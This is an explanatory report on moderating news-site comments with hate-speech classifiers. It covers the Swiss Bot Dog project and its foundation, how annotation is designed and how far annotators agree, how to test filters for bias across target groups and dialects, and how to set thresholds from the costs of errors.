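A comment section still needs daily filtering after a research grant ends. In February 2023 alliance F and ETH Zurich announced a non-profit to continue the work permanently, the Public Discourse Foundation, which opened that April. The charitable foundation Mercator Schweiz gave 300,000 Swiss francs over two years to set it up, and ETH contributed 100,000. Achermann left alliance F to direct the new foundation. Dominik Hangartner, an ETH professor and co-author of the classifier study, became president of its board.

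The foundation's first project was to help publishers moderate comments using "transparent algorithms". In a November talk, Achermann (2023) described one newspaper that received nearly 8,000 comments a day and moderated 86% of them by hand.

The plan's outcome is much less clear. Kotarcic and colleagues wrote in 2022 that moderators were using the pipeline, but did not say at which outlets or how many. The foundation's more recent public work is mostly monitoring, research and support for people under attack. In April 2026 Bonvallat presented it to the International Network Against Cyber Hate, which reports that the foundation collaborates directly with media outlets but names no newsroom that filters its comments with Bot Dog.

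Tamedia, a large Swiss publisher, told *Leserkommentare* that it trained its moderation tool on its own guidelines and its moderators' past practice, an approach Bot Dog's developers decided against. There is therefore no good evidence that a newsroom ran Bot Dog on its comments in 2025 or 2026. A confidential arrangement could exist, since the original partners were also anonymous, but Bot Dog is not proof that a similar partnership leads to a filter in daily use.

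The foundation's Public Discourse Indicator tracks hateful and toxic comments on Swiss news sites over time and marks major events on the timeline. In 2025, 5.4% of comments were hate speech, and 5% of commenters wrote 78% of the hate speech. Achermann's earlier figures, averaged over three newspapers, show an even higher concentration, with the most hateful 0.5% of users writing 55% of the hate speech.

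Figures like these suggest that a publisher could do more by dealing with a few hundred accounts than by scoring every comment. But the same 0.5% also wrote 19% of all comments and 16.5% of those that appeared on the sites. Banning them would remove about a sixth of a newspaper's published comments, many of which its moderators had found acceptable.

### What an NGO can do for a comment section

The Swiss partners took on several jobs, some of which conflict with each other. A publisher can ask an NGO to do only one of them.

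Defining hate speech takes the least work of any step but has the most influence, because every label depends on the definition. An NGO that works with the people under attack will know insults that an editor has never heard. The NGO can advise on the wording of the definition while the publisher makes the final decision.

Labelling takes far more people. Kotarcic and colleagues report that their students felt increasingly desensitised to hateful language and would later have labelled some comments differently. The media anthropologist Sahana Udupa argues that the choice of labellers matters as much as their number. Her project AI4Dignity asked fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya to collect and label examples from their own countries, because they knew the local politics and coded language. Udupa, Antonis Maronikolakis and Axel Wisiorek call for "ethical scaling", in which moderation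 systems grow through repeated, transparent rounds of work with such communities, and companies spread their moderation spending more equally across the world. The Swiss project had repeated rounds and local knowledge, but its main labellers were students, whom the researchers describe as a homogeneous group, rather than the people hate speech in Switzerland usually targets.

**Monitoring** means measuring hate speech without necessarily removing it. During Finland's 2017 municipal elections, several organisations worked together to search candidates' social media posts for hate speech with a classifier. Laaksonen and colleagues took part in the project and studied it in *The Datafication of Hate* (2020). They found that participants had hoped for an effective and neutral system but became more critical after using it. To make the software work, the participants had to reduce hate speech,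 a disputed idea, to a crude scale and rely heavily on individual words. A newspaper that publishes a monthly figure for hate in its comments faces the same temptation to treat the number as neutral, although a different definition would produce a different number.

Several people behind Bot Dog would rather answer hateful comments, a practice known as counterspeech, than delete them. The University of Zurich political scientist Karsten Donnay, another co-author of the study, told Eberhard in *Less Hate Online* that it is "not a good idea to exclude people from the conversation", since they can post elsewhere. The project's experiments on Twitter found that replies appealing to empathy worked better than other kinds. Asking the writer to think of a comparable experience in their own life was especially effective. Donnay acknowledges that the effect was small, with only a few of the hundreds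 of hateful messages disappearing after a reply. He hopes that replies also influence the many people who read a thread without writing in it. That would be a better reason to continue, but a count of deleted messages can't show whether it happens.

Counterspeech also conflicts with filtering, because nobody can answer a comment that the filter has removed. A publisher that wants both has to decide which comments are bad enough to reject and which to leave up and answer. It needs people to write those replies while the discussion is still going on.

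Auditors should be independent of the people who built the filter. The Public Discourse Foundation would be a poor choice to audit Bot Dog because it inherited the project and appointed one of its developers to chair the board. Using the same classifier to moderate comments and to measure how much hate remains would also be a mistake, because hateful comments it fails to recognise would stay on the site and be missing from the count. The figures would therefore look best for the kinds of hate the classifier misses most. An auditor should draw its own random sample of comments, with low scores as well as high ones, and have people label them without seeing the scores.

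**Hosting**, or providing the software, can leave the rules entirely to the publisher. The Mozilla Foundation, The New York Times and The Washington Post started the Coral Project in 2014 to write open-source commenting software that any newsroom could use. Vox Media took it over in 2019. The code outlasted the original partnership, which is a good reason to make open code a condition of any grant. The software still relied on Perspective for its toxicity scores.

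A newer partnership, the Public Spaces Incubator, tries to change what people write in the first place. In it, the American non-profit New_ Public works with public broadcasters, at first those of Canada, French-speaking Belgium, Germany and Switzerland. New_ Public's *Designing Public Conversation* criticises existing comment sections because the loudest people can post as often as they like while most readers never take part. The partners developed more than 100 prototypes in a year and consulted over 200 people, according to New_ Public's *Public Spaces Incubator unveils innovative concepts for better online public conversations* (2024). One prototype replaces the like button with a slider, on which readers place themselves between two positions and can add a comment. In another, readers state their role in a story, such as student or lecturer in a university strike, and journalists can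 then invite the groups that are missing.

These ideas are attractive because they don't require anyone to define hate speech. So far, though, the published evidence covers what people thought of early designs, not whether people behave better when using them. A broadcaster that adopts the slider will still need somebody to check the comments attached to it.

### Should an advocacy group define acceptable speech?

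Alliance F campaigns for women's interests, so a reader who disagrees with its politics may fairly ask why it should influence what appears under a newspaper article. In her interview with Leitenberg, Bonvallat argues that an unregulated internet is not a free space, because a small number of hateful users take up a huge amount of room and the people they attack withdraw from public life. She says that some Swiss politicians no longer speak on certain subjects because of threats. She acknowledges that the project does not yet have figures showing that violent comments in Switzerland affect women more than men.

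This is a good argument for moderating comments, but it doesn't settle who should write the definition. That question is harder to dismiss because political orientation is the most common target in the project's collection. It appears in 37% of the examples labelled as hate speech, ahead of nationality, skin colour and origin at 34%. Just over half of all the targets the labellers marked fall in the groups the researchers added to the United Nations core. One of their examples of hate speech is the old joke that the Greens are like watermelons, green outside and red inside. Many editors would readily publish that joke, and a conservative reader whose comment was removed for it would have a legitimate complaint.

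The definition is also wider than Swiss criminal law. Bonvallat points out that the relevant article of the penal code doesn't cover sexist insults. A newspaper may be stricter than the law, and most house rules are. But Bot Dog returns a single score, so a moderator can't tell whether it reflects an ethnic slur or a jibe at a political party, and a publisher can't switch off the political category. The researchers chose a single score partly because they had too few examples for some target groups to train a separate category for each.

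Achermann said that moderation always involves some censorship and that the balance is hard to find. The preference for counterspeech is partly a response to this problem, because a reply leaves the original comment in place. The University of Zurich's Digital Society Initiative (DSI) says a related project aims to improve public discourse without resorting to censorship. That defence works for volunteers who answer comments, but it is weaker when the same classifier scores help a newspaper decide what to reject.

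A better defence is that every filter depends on somebody's definition. Perspective's customers relied on the judgement of Jigsaw, its crowd workers and The New York Times's moderators. Alliance F's views are at least well known, and Kotarcic and colleagues published their definition, the background of their labellers and the labellers' disagreements. Few commercial suppliers disclose that much. Readers can criticise a published definition, even if they had no part in writing it.

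The funding should be disclosed just as openly. Besides Migros and Mercator Schweiz, the project's supporters included a bank's anniversary foundation, several cities and cantons, the federal innovation agency Innosuisse and the Federal Office of Communications. Having many funders makes a project less dependent on any one of them. Still, some readers will object to public money in a system that helps decide which political comments a newspaper publishes, and they shouldn't have to learn about it from the acknowledgements of a research paper.

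A publisher can keep most of the benefits of such a partnership and avoid the most serious part of the objection. It should write the definition itself, after hearing from the NGO, and state whether attacks on parties and their voters count. The Swiss labels record the target of each hateful comment, so the researchers could train a version without the political examples for a newspaper that wants a narrower rule. The publisher could also ask a second group with different politics to label the same few hundred comments. The rule is probably clear for comments that both groups label the same way, and an editor should decide the rest.

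Users will still hold editors responsible for moderation when publishers work with outside partners. *Bekämpfung von digitaler Hassrede aus der Perspektive der Nutzenden*, a Swiss study of how users see online hate, found that users know little about how to report it on news sites and firmly believe that dealing with it is the editors' job.

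## Turning house rules into labels and testing the model

A site's experienced moderators understand a rule such as "Treat others with respect", but a classifier learns only from comments that people have already labelled. A publisher that instead puts its rules in a language model's prompt still needs labelled comments to check whether the model applies them correctly. In both cases, someone has to turn each rule into questions that a person can answer about a single comment.

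### From a rule to a label

The categories determine what the filter will look for. *Digital Guardians* (Weber, Huber and colleagues, 2025) uses a collection of reader comments from German newspapers, including the Frankfurter Rundschau. The collection's definition of hate speech comes from the newspapers' codes of conduct and covers racism, misogyny, antisemitism, insults, vulgar language and harassment. The annotators (the people who assign labels) could choose only "hate speech" or "not hate speech", so a comment saying that the smaller the brain, the bigger the mouth is labelled hate speech. These labels would suit a newspaper that deletes both slurs and insults, but using them to report how much hate a newspaper receives would greatly overstate the problem.

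A publisher can avoid this by giving separate labels to comments that it would treat differently. If it deletes ethnic slurs automatically but wants a moderator to look at insults, it needs at least two labels.

Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020), in *Annotating for Hate Speech*, go further and argue that annotators shouldn't have to decide whether a comment is hate speech at all, because everyone draws the line in a different place. Working with comments from Maltese news sites, they replaced that decision with a series of narrower questions:

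1. Does the comment express a positive, negative or neutral attitude?
2. If it is negative, does it target an individual or a group? If an individual, is it because of a group that person belongs to? Which group?
3. How does the writer express the attitude: with a derogatory term, generalisation, insult, sarcasm, stereotype, suggestion or threat? If there is a suggestion, does it call for violence?

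The researchers then derive the label from the answers. They count a comment as hate speech if it is negative, targets a minority and contains a suggestion or a threat. One reader wrote that "Malta simply has not got the room to keep receiving these people". An annotator would probably record a negative attitude to migrants and a generalisation, but no threat, so the comment would not count. A newspaper with stricter rules could count generalisations too and update all its labels without anyone rereading the comments.

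To test the step-by-step questions, the researchers gave the same 15 comments to two groups of 12 people. One group read the definition in the Maltese criminal code and answered yes or no, and its members agreed with each other 76.8% of the time. The group that used the questions agreed 84.6% of the time, once the researchers had converted its answers into yes or no. Fifteen comments is a very small test, and part of the improvement may come from the researchers making the final yes-or-no decision themselves. That also appeals to a publisher, which would rather have its editors set the standard than leave it to each annotator.

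Some participants said they were tempted to call a comment negative when it merely contradicted their own opinion. Good instructions warn against this and include examples of how to label common borderline cases, such as a slur quoted in order to condemn it, a joke, or an attack on a political party. Kotarcic and colleagues report that the students who labelled the Swiss comments had the most trouble with humour and angry personal opinions, and never agreed on some sarcastic comments, even after discussion.

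Other comments are ambiguous. Under a story about a Nigerian woman trying to bring one of her children to Malta, a reader asked the authorities to let her "unite with her daughter in Nigeria". This could be sympathy or a call to deport her. Annotators need a way to mark such comments as unclear, because otherwise they will guess and the classifier will learn from their guesses.

The instructions should also specify what annotators may look at. The Swiss students could open a comment's article, but Bot Dog processes only the comment. When a label depends on the article, the classifier lacks the information it needs to learn the distinction. The annotators of the German collection therefore recorded whether they had enough context to judge. One of them labelled the half-finished complaint "Wir werden nur verar…" ("We're just being p…") as hate speech but noted that the context was insufficient.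 A publisher could leave such comments out of the training data and send similar ones to a moderator.

### Where the labels come from

The easiest labels to obtain are those moderators have already produced. The Times of Malta gave Assimakopoulos and colleagues more than 2.5 million comments from 2008 to 2017, about 380,000 of which its moderators had deleted. *No Time Like the Present* (2022) describes a similar archive from one of Germany's largest newspapers, where moderators check every comment before publication. The archive labels accepted comments 0 and rejected comments 1.

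A racist comment, a libel and an advertisement all get a 1, so the label doesn't distinguish between them. Most of Der Standard's archive has the same limitation. Der Standard's moderators labelled some posts in detail, and the categories Krejca and colleagues list for these posts include personal stories and arguments. A publisher could use those categories to train a model to find comments worth promoting.

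Archived decisions also reflect moderators' old habits. If moderators used to delete criticism of the newspaper's own columnists more readily than criticism of politicians, a model trained on their decisions will do the same, and a test on the same archive will count this as correct. Standards may also differ between sections of one newspaper, as Rajadesingan expects they do at The New York Times, whose first model learned from all its moderators' past decisions. On a site that checks comments only after readers report them, a comment may be labelled "accepted" only because nobody reported it.

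Paid annotators can apply a new rule from the first day. *From Languages to Geographies* (2024) describes a collection of 85,000 comments from the German newspaper Rheinische Post. Five crowd workers reviewed each comment. For *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023), Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues paid crowd workers in the United States ten cents a comment. At that rate, five opinions on each of 10,000 comments would cost $5,000.

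Crowd workers don't know the newspaper, and they often judge comments by a general sense of what is rude rather than by its specific rules. Jigsaw gave its workers only eight examples for orientation, according to Rieder and Skop. Volunteers may know the subject much better but may also be stricter than the moderators.

Experienced moderators and other experts know the rules and the relevant law. Twelve of them, supervised by a lead moderator, labelled the part of the German collection that Weber and colleagues used for their test. But their time is expensive, and labelling takes them away from moderating comments.

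Most publishers should combine the three. They can search the archive for comments likely to break a rule, pay annotators to label them, and keep the moderators for disputed cases and for the comments that will test the finished model. In the last phase of the Swiss project, two assistants labelled each comment independently and a third decided when they disagreed. This care matters most for the test comments, because mistakes in their labels directly distort the score that the publisher will rely on, while those in the training labels can partly cancel out over thousands of examples.

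### How agreement limits a test score

Two moderators can agree on most comments and still often disagree about which ones to flag. Suppose they read the same 1,000 comments, each flags 100, and they agree on 900 of the 1,000. Then they flagged only 50 comments in common. The other 850 agreements are on comments that neither flagged and that hardly anyone would flag.

Researchers therefore subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, Cohen's kappa is

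κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Two people who each flag a random 10% of comments will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa for the two moderators is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa makes the same correction for chance with larger groups, and Krippendorff's alpha also works when annotators have skipped some comments.

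| Comments | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rheinische Post | Five crowd workers per comment | 0.19 (alpha) |
| Swiss news comments and tweets | Student assistants | 0.3–0.4 (alpha) |
| Maltese news comments, yes or no | 12 people, mostly academics and students | 0.54 (Fleiss' kappa) |
| Maltese news comments, step-by-step questions | Another 12 people | 0.69 (Fleiss' kappa) |
| German newspaper comments | 12 experts | 0.61 (Fleiss' kappa) |
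| German Facebook posts about foreigners | Two experts | 0.68–0.78 (Cohen's kappa) |

Annotators in these projects answered different questions about different comments, so the table can't prove that experts are better than crowd workers. It does suggest that a clear question and some training help, and that even experts disagree a good deal.

If a classifier copies the second moderator perfectly and the publisher tests it on the first moderator's labels, it finds 50 of the 100 comments she marked, and 50 of its own 100 flags are right. Its F1 score is 50, although it makes the same decisions as an experienced moderator. Another classifier might score 80 on the same test, which would mean it agrees with the first moderator more than her colleague does. It may have learned the rule very well or learned her habits.

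Bot Dog's F1 score of 80.5 needs the same caution. Most of the Swiss comments got only one label each, from a student, and students often disagreed when several labelled the same comment. The score therefore mainly measures how well the classifier predicts one student's label. When labels are this uncertain, a one-point difference in score isn't a good reason to choose one product over another.

### Political disagreement

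Weerasooriya and colleagues studied disagreement about political comments on a much larger scale. They ran nine classifiers on three million comments, a million each from the YouTube channels of the American broadcasters CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Eight were models that the researchers had trained on well-known public collections of offensive posts, and the ninth was Detoxify. They called this a noise audit, which checks how much decisions vary between competent decision-makers and has the practical advantage of not requiring anyone to know the right answer.

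The nine classifiers agreed poorly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.27 for CNN, 0.25 for Fox News and 0.22 for MSNBC. Nearly half of the comments were flagged by none of them, about 17.5% by exactly one, and only 0.03% by all nine. A site that deleted whatever its classifier flagged would have removed a comment in that 17.5% only if it used the one classifier that had flagged the comment.

The researchers also had Americans of different political views judge 2,310 comments. About 20 crowd workers judged each one, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. Democrats and Independents agreed most, with a kappa of only 0.43. On comments about guns, some pairs of groups agreed less often than chance would predict. Disagreement is probably lower in an ordinary comment section, because the researchers deliberately included many comments on which the classifiers had disagreed.

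The disagreement was partly about style. Republicans found 94% of the comments containing the word "fuck" offensive, compared with 88% for Democrats. They also disagreed about content, as when Democrats but not Republicans took offence at a comment that contained no swearing but described Covid warnings as fear-mongering.

The wording of the question also mattered. Democrats and Republicans each wanted only 23% of the general political comments they found offensive removed from social media, and Independents wanted 17% removed. A publisher that asks annotators "Is this offensive?" and deletes every comment that gets a yes will delete several times more than those annotators want deleted. It should instead ask whether the comment breaks a specific rule.

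High agreement among annotators can also be misleading. When the researchers asked participants to guess what the other political groups would find offensive, Democrats and Independents agreed closely about what would offend Republicans but were often wrong. Annotators who share a political outlook could therefore label comments very consistently while misjudging what many of the newsroom's readers find offensive.

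Mitchell Gordon, a computer scientist, compared annotators to a jury in an interview with Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. If most of them call a comment toxic, the software learns that it is toxic, and the minority's view disappears. A publisher that buys a product usually can't find out who the annotators were. If it commissions its own labels, it can recruit annotators of different backgrounds and keep every answer as well as the majority's. Then it can check whether the filter's decisions mostly match one group's answers.

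### The Swiss label test

Kotarcic and colleagues tested how much the treatment of one category matters. They had to decide what to do with "toxic" comments, the insults with no recognisable target group, in a classifier meant for hate speech, and they tried three versions:

| Treatment of toxic comments | F1 |
|---|---|
| Counted as hate speech | 79.2 |
| Left out | 79.8 |
| Counted as harmless | 71.8 |

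The first version also included tweets. It scored 79.6 on comments alone, so leaving out the toxic comments barely changed the score.

Counting insults as harmless lowered the score by about eight points. The model now had to separate insults from hate speech, which is difficult because the two often use the same words. A newspaper that allows "you're an idiot" but deletes racist abuse needs this distinction, so the lower score does not mean that this version had the worst labels.

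The task was easier for the version without toxic comments. The project normally set aside a fifth of its labelled data for testing, so comments left out of the data were presumably missing from the test too. The 79.8 score is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier would handle the insults that real readers will keep posting.

The researchers chose this version anyway, after reading its predictions. They found that it flagged fewer plain insults and more attacks on specific groups, an improvement that barely showed in the scores. Any publisher comparing two versions of a filter can also read a few hundred comments on which the versions disagree.

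### The same model at another outlet

The researchers then trained a model on comments from one news site. It scored 78.8 on new comments from the same site, 75.5 on a second site, 94.1 on a third and 65.4 on Twitter. The highest score came from a site the model had never seen, but that may not mean the model worked best there.

Kotarcic and colleagues attribute the score of 94.1 to clearer cases of hate speech on the third site, but the way they calculated it offers another possible explanation. They used weighted F1, which averages the separate F1 scores for hateful and harmless comments, giving more weight to the larger group. If nearly all the test comments belong to one group, the model's performance on the other barely affects the score.

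Suppose 96 of every 100 test comments belong to the same group, and a useless model puts every comment in that group. For the large group, its precision is 96% and its recall 100%, which gives an F1 of 98. For the small group, its F1 is 0. The weighted average is

0.96 × 98 + 0.04 × 0 ≈ 94.

This useless model would have a weighted precision of 92.2 and a weighted recall of 96.0, exactly the figures the researchers report for the third site. The 94.1 is therefore no evidence that their model could tell hateful comments from harmless ones there, although the match doesn't prove that it gave every comment the same answer. To judge how well it separated the two, a reader would need the precision and recall for hateful comments alone.

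The drop of more than 13 points on Twitter, where posts are shorter and come without an article, shows that a filter can lose much of its accuracy when it is applied to a different kind of text. Adding training data from elsewhere did not reliably help either. A model trained on both tweets and comments scored 74.9 on the first news site, about four points less than the one trained on that site's comments alone. Adding comments from the third site to the training data slightly lowered the score on the second, to 75.0.

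A supplier's test results from other publishers are therefore weak evidence of how its filter will work on a new site.

### A test before launch

The publisher should decide how to measure success before it sees any results. Weber and colleagues compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, with Perspective and OpenAI's free moderation service. GPT-4o did best, and it beat a model trained on the same newspapers' comments by about five percentage points. The measure they used favours recall, because the newspapers' moderators wanted to miss as little hate speech as possible and reviewed every comment anyway. A publisher that plans to delete comments automatically should care more about precision, and a different model might have done best on a measure that favours it.

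The comparison also gave GPT-4o an advantage, because its prompt contained the newspapers' definition of hate speech while the two services applied their own. This is fair for a publisher choosing a product, because it needs the filter that best follows its rules, but the result is not a ranking of the underlying models.

As in an independent audit, the test should centre on a random sample of comments that people label without seeing the model's scores. The sample should come from the outlet's own recent comments, including rejected ones, and exclude any used to train the model. Kotarcic and colleagues describe using a sample after deployment that was drawn only from comments the filter had flagged. Such a sample shows how many flags are right but not how much the filter misses.

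The sample has to be larger than most people expect. If 3% of comments are hateful, a random sample of 2,000 contains about 60 hateful ones. If the filter catches 48 of them, its measured recall is 80%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be from 68% to 88%. Even at ten seconds a comment, two people labeling the whole sample independently need about 11 hours in total.

An average can also hide large differences, so the publisher should break the errors down by topic, language, dialect and the group that a comment mentions. For each, it needs the share of acceptable comments that the filter flags and the share of rule-breaking comments that it misses. A random sample is usually too small for this. If a tenth of the 60 hateful comments attack Muslims, the publisher has only six cases, and one mistake changes the share missed by 17 percentage points. The publisher should search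 for more comments about each group and keep them apart from the random sample so that they don't distort the overall figures.

If the filter flags acceptable comments more often when they mention Muslims, real comments alone don't show whether it is reacting to the word "Muslim" or to a generally angrier tone in those comments. Testers can check this with paired sentences. They write a sentence such as "My neighbours are Muslims and we had dinner together", replace "Muslims" with "Catholics", "Albanians" and so on, and compare the scores. Any difference must come from the group named, because nothing else has changed. The test needs hateful sentences too, because a filter can also miss more hate against some groups than others.

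Jigsaw used this method to address the high toxicity scores Perspective gave harmless comments containing words like "gay". Rieder and Skop describe how its researchers chose 51 terms for social identities and put them into toxic and harmless sentences. The researchers traced the problem to the training data, where some of these terms appeared mostly in toxic comments, and added Wikipedia articles that used the terms neutrally. This worked well for the chosen terms, but such a test can't detect bias against groups missing from the list. A Swiss newspaper would have to add terms for people from the Balkans, and an Austrian one would have to make its own additions.

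### Uneven errors in current models

In September 2026, Wang and Song ran a large test of this kind on four current language models in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. They took 421 sentence templates from HateCheck, a public set of English test cases, and filled each with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The models' overall balanced accuracy was between 95% and 97%. This measure is the average of the share of hateful sentences they caught and the share of harmless ones they let through.

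Two of the models nevertheless missed attacks on women more often than the same attacks on other groups. For each hateful sentence, Wang and Song compared a model's error for one group with its average error for the other six. Tencent's Hy4 Preview missed attacks on women 8.3 percentage points more often, and DeepSeek Flash missed them 4.4 points more often. For MiniMax M3.1 Flash, changing the group altered the verdict on fewer than 1% of the hateful sentences.

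The models also had to give reasons, which suggest what went wrong. One of the hateful sentences that Hy4 missed was "I really can't stand women like you." In cases like this, the model often explained that the writer merely disliked an individual, while it treated the same words about trans people as an attack on a group. (A model's stated reason may not be the real cause of its decision, but the contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 sentences that Wang and Song compared for Hy4.)

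Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt, which explicitly lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women remained. The definition doesn't mention immigrants, and one model then began to miss attacks on them. A publisher that puts house rules in a prompt should therefore name every group it wants to protect, and should still test whether the model follows the rules.

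According to Wang and Song, researchers reported in 2021 that older classifiers had the same weakness, making about twice as many errors on abuse of women as on abuse of other groups. Two of four current models still have it, so a publisher has good reason to repeat the test with every new model. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so newer models may have been trained on its sentences, and a publisher will learn more from pairs it writes itself.

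The evidence on false positives is less consistent. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services often flagged reclaimed slurs, replies that condemned hate speech, and harmless sentences just because they named a group. The services also missed a lot of indirect hate speech. Wang and Song found that most differences in false positives between groups disappeared once they compared identical sentences. The differences had come mainly from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some of the groups. Newer language models may no longer flag sentences just for containing words like "gay", or the choice of test sentences may explain part of the earlier difference. Either way, a publisher whose readers include members of these groups should test reclaimed words separately.

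Rajadesingan, citing a 2020 New York Times essay by Salganik and Lee, writes that moderators are acutely aware that these systems can be biased. But without a test, someone who reads comments one at a time has little chance of noticing that a filter misses eight more attacks in every hundred when the target is a woman.

### Language and dialect

The paired method also works for comparing languages. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara and colleagues translated German tweets about Covid vaccines into English and scored both versions with Perspective. In a random sample of 10,000, the German version typically scored 0.085 higher. At a threshold of 0.7, a site would have removed about ten times as many tweets in German as in English.

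Machine translation can soften swear words, which might have explained the result, so the researchers also compared Italian tweets with their English translations and found almost no difference in scores. When they translated Italian tweets into German, the German versions again scored higher. Even German summaries of Wikipedia articles scored higher than English ones. More than 10% of tweets from German-speaking countries received one of a handful of exact scores, which suggests a fault in the model rather than ruder tweets.

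The researchers collected these scores in 2022 and 2023, and Perspective is about to close. A publisher that moves to another service shouldn't assume it is free of the problem, especially if the publisher plans to use the same threshold for two languages.

Dialect can lead classifiers to flag harmless comments or miss hateful ones. Wang and Song's review of earlier research reports that classifiers tend to flag harmless comments in African American English. Their own test changed the group in each sentence but not the dialect, so it can't show whether current models still do this. In Switzerland, Kotarcic and colleagues found that at one stage their classifier recognised hate speech much more readily in German from Germany than in tweets with a distinctly Swiss background, probably because its underlying model had been trained mainly on German texts from Germany.

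A newspaper can check whether its filter treats dialect differently without a research team. It can ask moderators who speak the local dialect to rewrite 200 acceptable and 200 hateful comments in that dialect, keeping the meaning the same, and then run both versions through the filter. If the filter flags 10 of the acceptable comments in the standard language and 30 in dialect, the newspaper shouldn't let it reject dialect comments without a moderator reading them.

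## Setting the thresholds and deciding who sets them

Two newspapers with the same software can run very different comment sections if they set different thresholds. Every threshold depends on how many acceptable comments a newspaper is willing to reject to keep one hateful comment off its site. Once somebody has decided this, the thresholds follow from simple arithmetic.

### The rule for a site without moderators

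Suppose a site has no moderators, so its software has to publish or reject every comment. Suppose also that its scores are calibrated, so 40% of the comments that score 0.4 break the rules. Let c_FN be the cost of a false negative (publishing a comment that breaks the rules) and c_FP the cost of a false positive (rejecting an acceptable one). For a comment with score *p*, publishing costs *p* × c_FN on average and rejecting costs (1 − *p*) × c_FP. Rejecting is cheaper when

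*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The threshold depends only on how bad publishing a hateful comment is relative to rejecting an acceptable one, so nobody has to put a monetary value on either mistake. If both are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If publishing a hateful comment is twice as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.33. If rejecting an acceptable one is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9.

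A threshold of 0.33 may look very low, because almost two thirds of the comments that score just above it are acceptable. An editor who can't accept that doesn't really believe a missed hateful comment is twice as bad as a wrongful rejection. It is better to discover this when calculating the threshold than through readers' complaints.

Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023), in *How do you feel?*, derive a similar formula that compares the harm of a wrong decision with the benefit of a right one. They test three hate speech models on data from familiar and unfamiliar sources. On unfamiliar data, a model had to be much more confident before its decision was worth accepting without a human check. A publisher that buys a filter trained on other sites' comments should therefore begin with cautious thresholds.

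### The rule for a site with moderators

A site with moderators has a third option, which is to have someone read the comment. Let *r* be the cost of one such check, and assume for now that moderators never make mistakes. The site should then

- publish the comment if *p* < r / c_FN,
- reject it if *p* > 1 − r / c_FP,
- and send it to a moderator otherwise.

If r = 0.1, c_FN = 2 and c_FP = 1, the site publishes comments that score below 0.05, rejects those above 0.90 and has moderators read the rest. This publisher would have moderators read up to 20 comments to catch one hateful comment, and up to ten to save one acceptable comment from rejection. Comments scoring below 0.05 or above 0.90 would require more reading than that.

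The cost of a check includes more than the moderator's wages. Under pre-moderation the writer has to wait, and under post-moderation a hateful comment stays visible until someone gets to it. Lammerts and colleagues count this delay as a cost to users. A publisher with few moderators can also raise *r* until the number of comments between the thresholds matches what its staff can read:

| Cost of a check (*r*) | Publish below | Reject above |
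|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the last row, checking is too expensive to ever be worthwhile, so the site returns to the single threshold of 0.33.

The formulas can also be used to work out costs from thresholds. The site in the tram example published comments below 0.30 and rejected those above 0.90. If its scores are calibrated and a check costs 0.1, those thresholds suit a publisher that considers a missed hateful comment only a third as bad as a wrongful rejection. Few editors would say they hold that view, but many have probably never worked out what their thresholds imply.

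Moderators make mistakes, which makes their checks less valuable. If they misjudge 10% of hateful comments and 10% of acceptable ones, the thresholds in the example move from 0.05 and 0.90 to about 0.11 and 0.73. The software should then decide more comments alone, because a moderator may mistakenly publish a comment that is very probably hateful. The low agreement between people who label comments suggests that 10% is not pessimistic.

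The rule also treats all hateful comments as equally harmful, although a death threat is much worse than a sneer. A publisher whose classifier scores threats separately can set a higher c_FN for threats. If c_FN = 10 and r = 0.1, a moderator would read every comment with at least a 1% chance of being a threat.

### What the Swiss scores show

Real scores are rarely calibrated. After deploying Bot Dog, Kotarcic and colleagues had people check 33,822 items that the classifier had scored at 0.5 or higher. The last two columns of this table show what would happen if a site rejected everything in a given score band or higher.

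| Score | Hateful | Harmless | Hateful share of band | Precision of rejections | Share of hateful items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90–1.00 | 3,601 | 394 | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 0.85–0.89 | 2,946 | 1,006 | 75% | 82% | 36% |
| 0.80–0.84 | 2,512 | 1,253 | 67% | 77% | 49% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 4,197 | 3,755 | 53% | 67% | 72% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 3,274 | 4,677 | 41% | 60% | 90% |
| 0.50–0.59 | 1,897 | 4,310 | 31% | 54% | 100% |

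The classifier's scores overstated the likelihood that an item was hateful. Only 53% of the items scored in the 0.70s were hateful, and only 31% of those scored in the 0.50s. A publisher that put these scores straight into the formulas would reject far more harmless comments than it intended, so it should use the observed shares instead.

With the costs from the example, a site without moderators should reject any item with more than a 33% chance of being hateful. It should therefore reject everything scoring 0.60 or higher, where at least 41% of the items in each band are hateful, and publish the band below, where 31% are. A site with moderators should automatically reject only items with at least a 90% chance of being hateful. The top band barely reaches 90% on average, and its lower end probably falls short. Moderators would therefore have to read all 29,827 items scoring below 0.90, or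 88% of the total, and some of those above.

Kotarcic and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.90 and advise against going below 0.85. At 0.85, about 80% of the flagged items are still hateful, but that figure includes items that a site would already reject at 0.90. The effect of lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 depends only on the items that score between the two. The change would reject another 2,946 hateful items and 1,006 harmless ones, about one harmless item for every three hateful ones. A publisher that would not accept this ratio should stay at 0.90.

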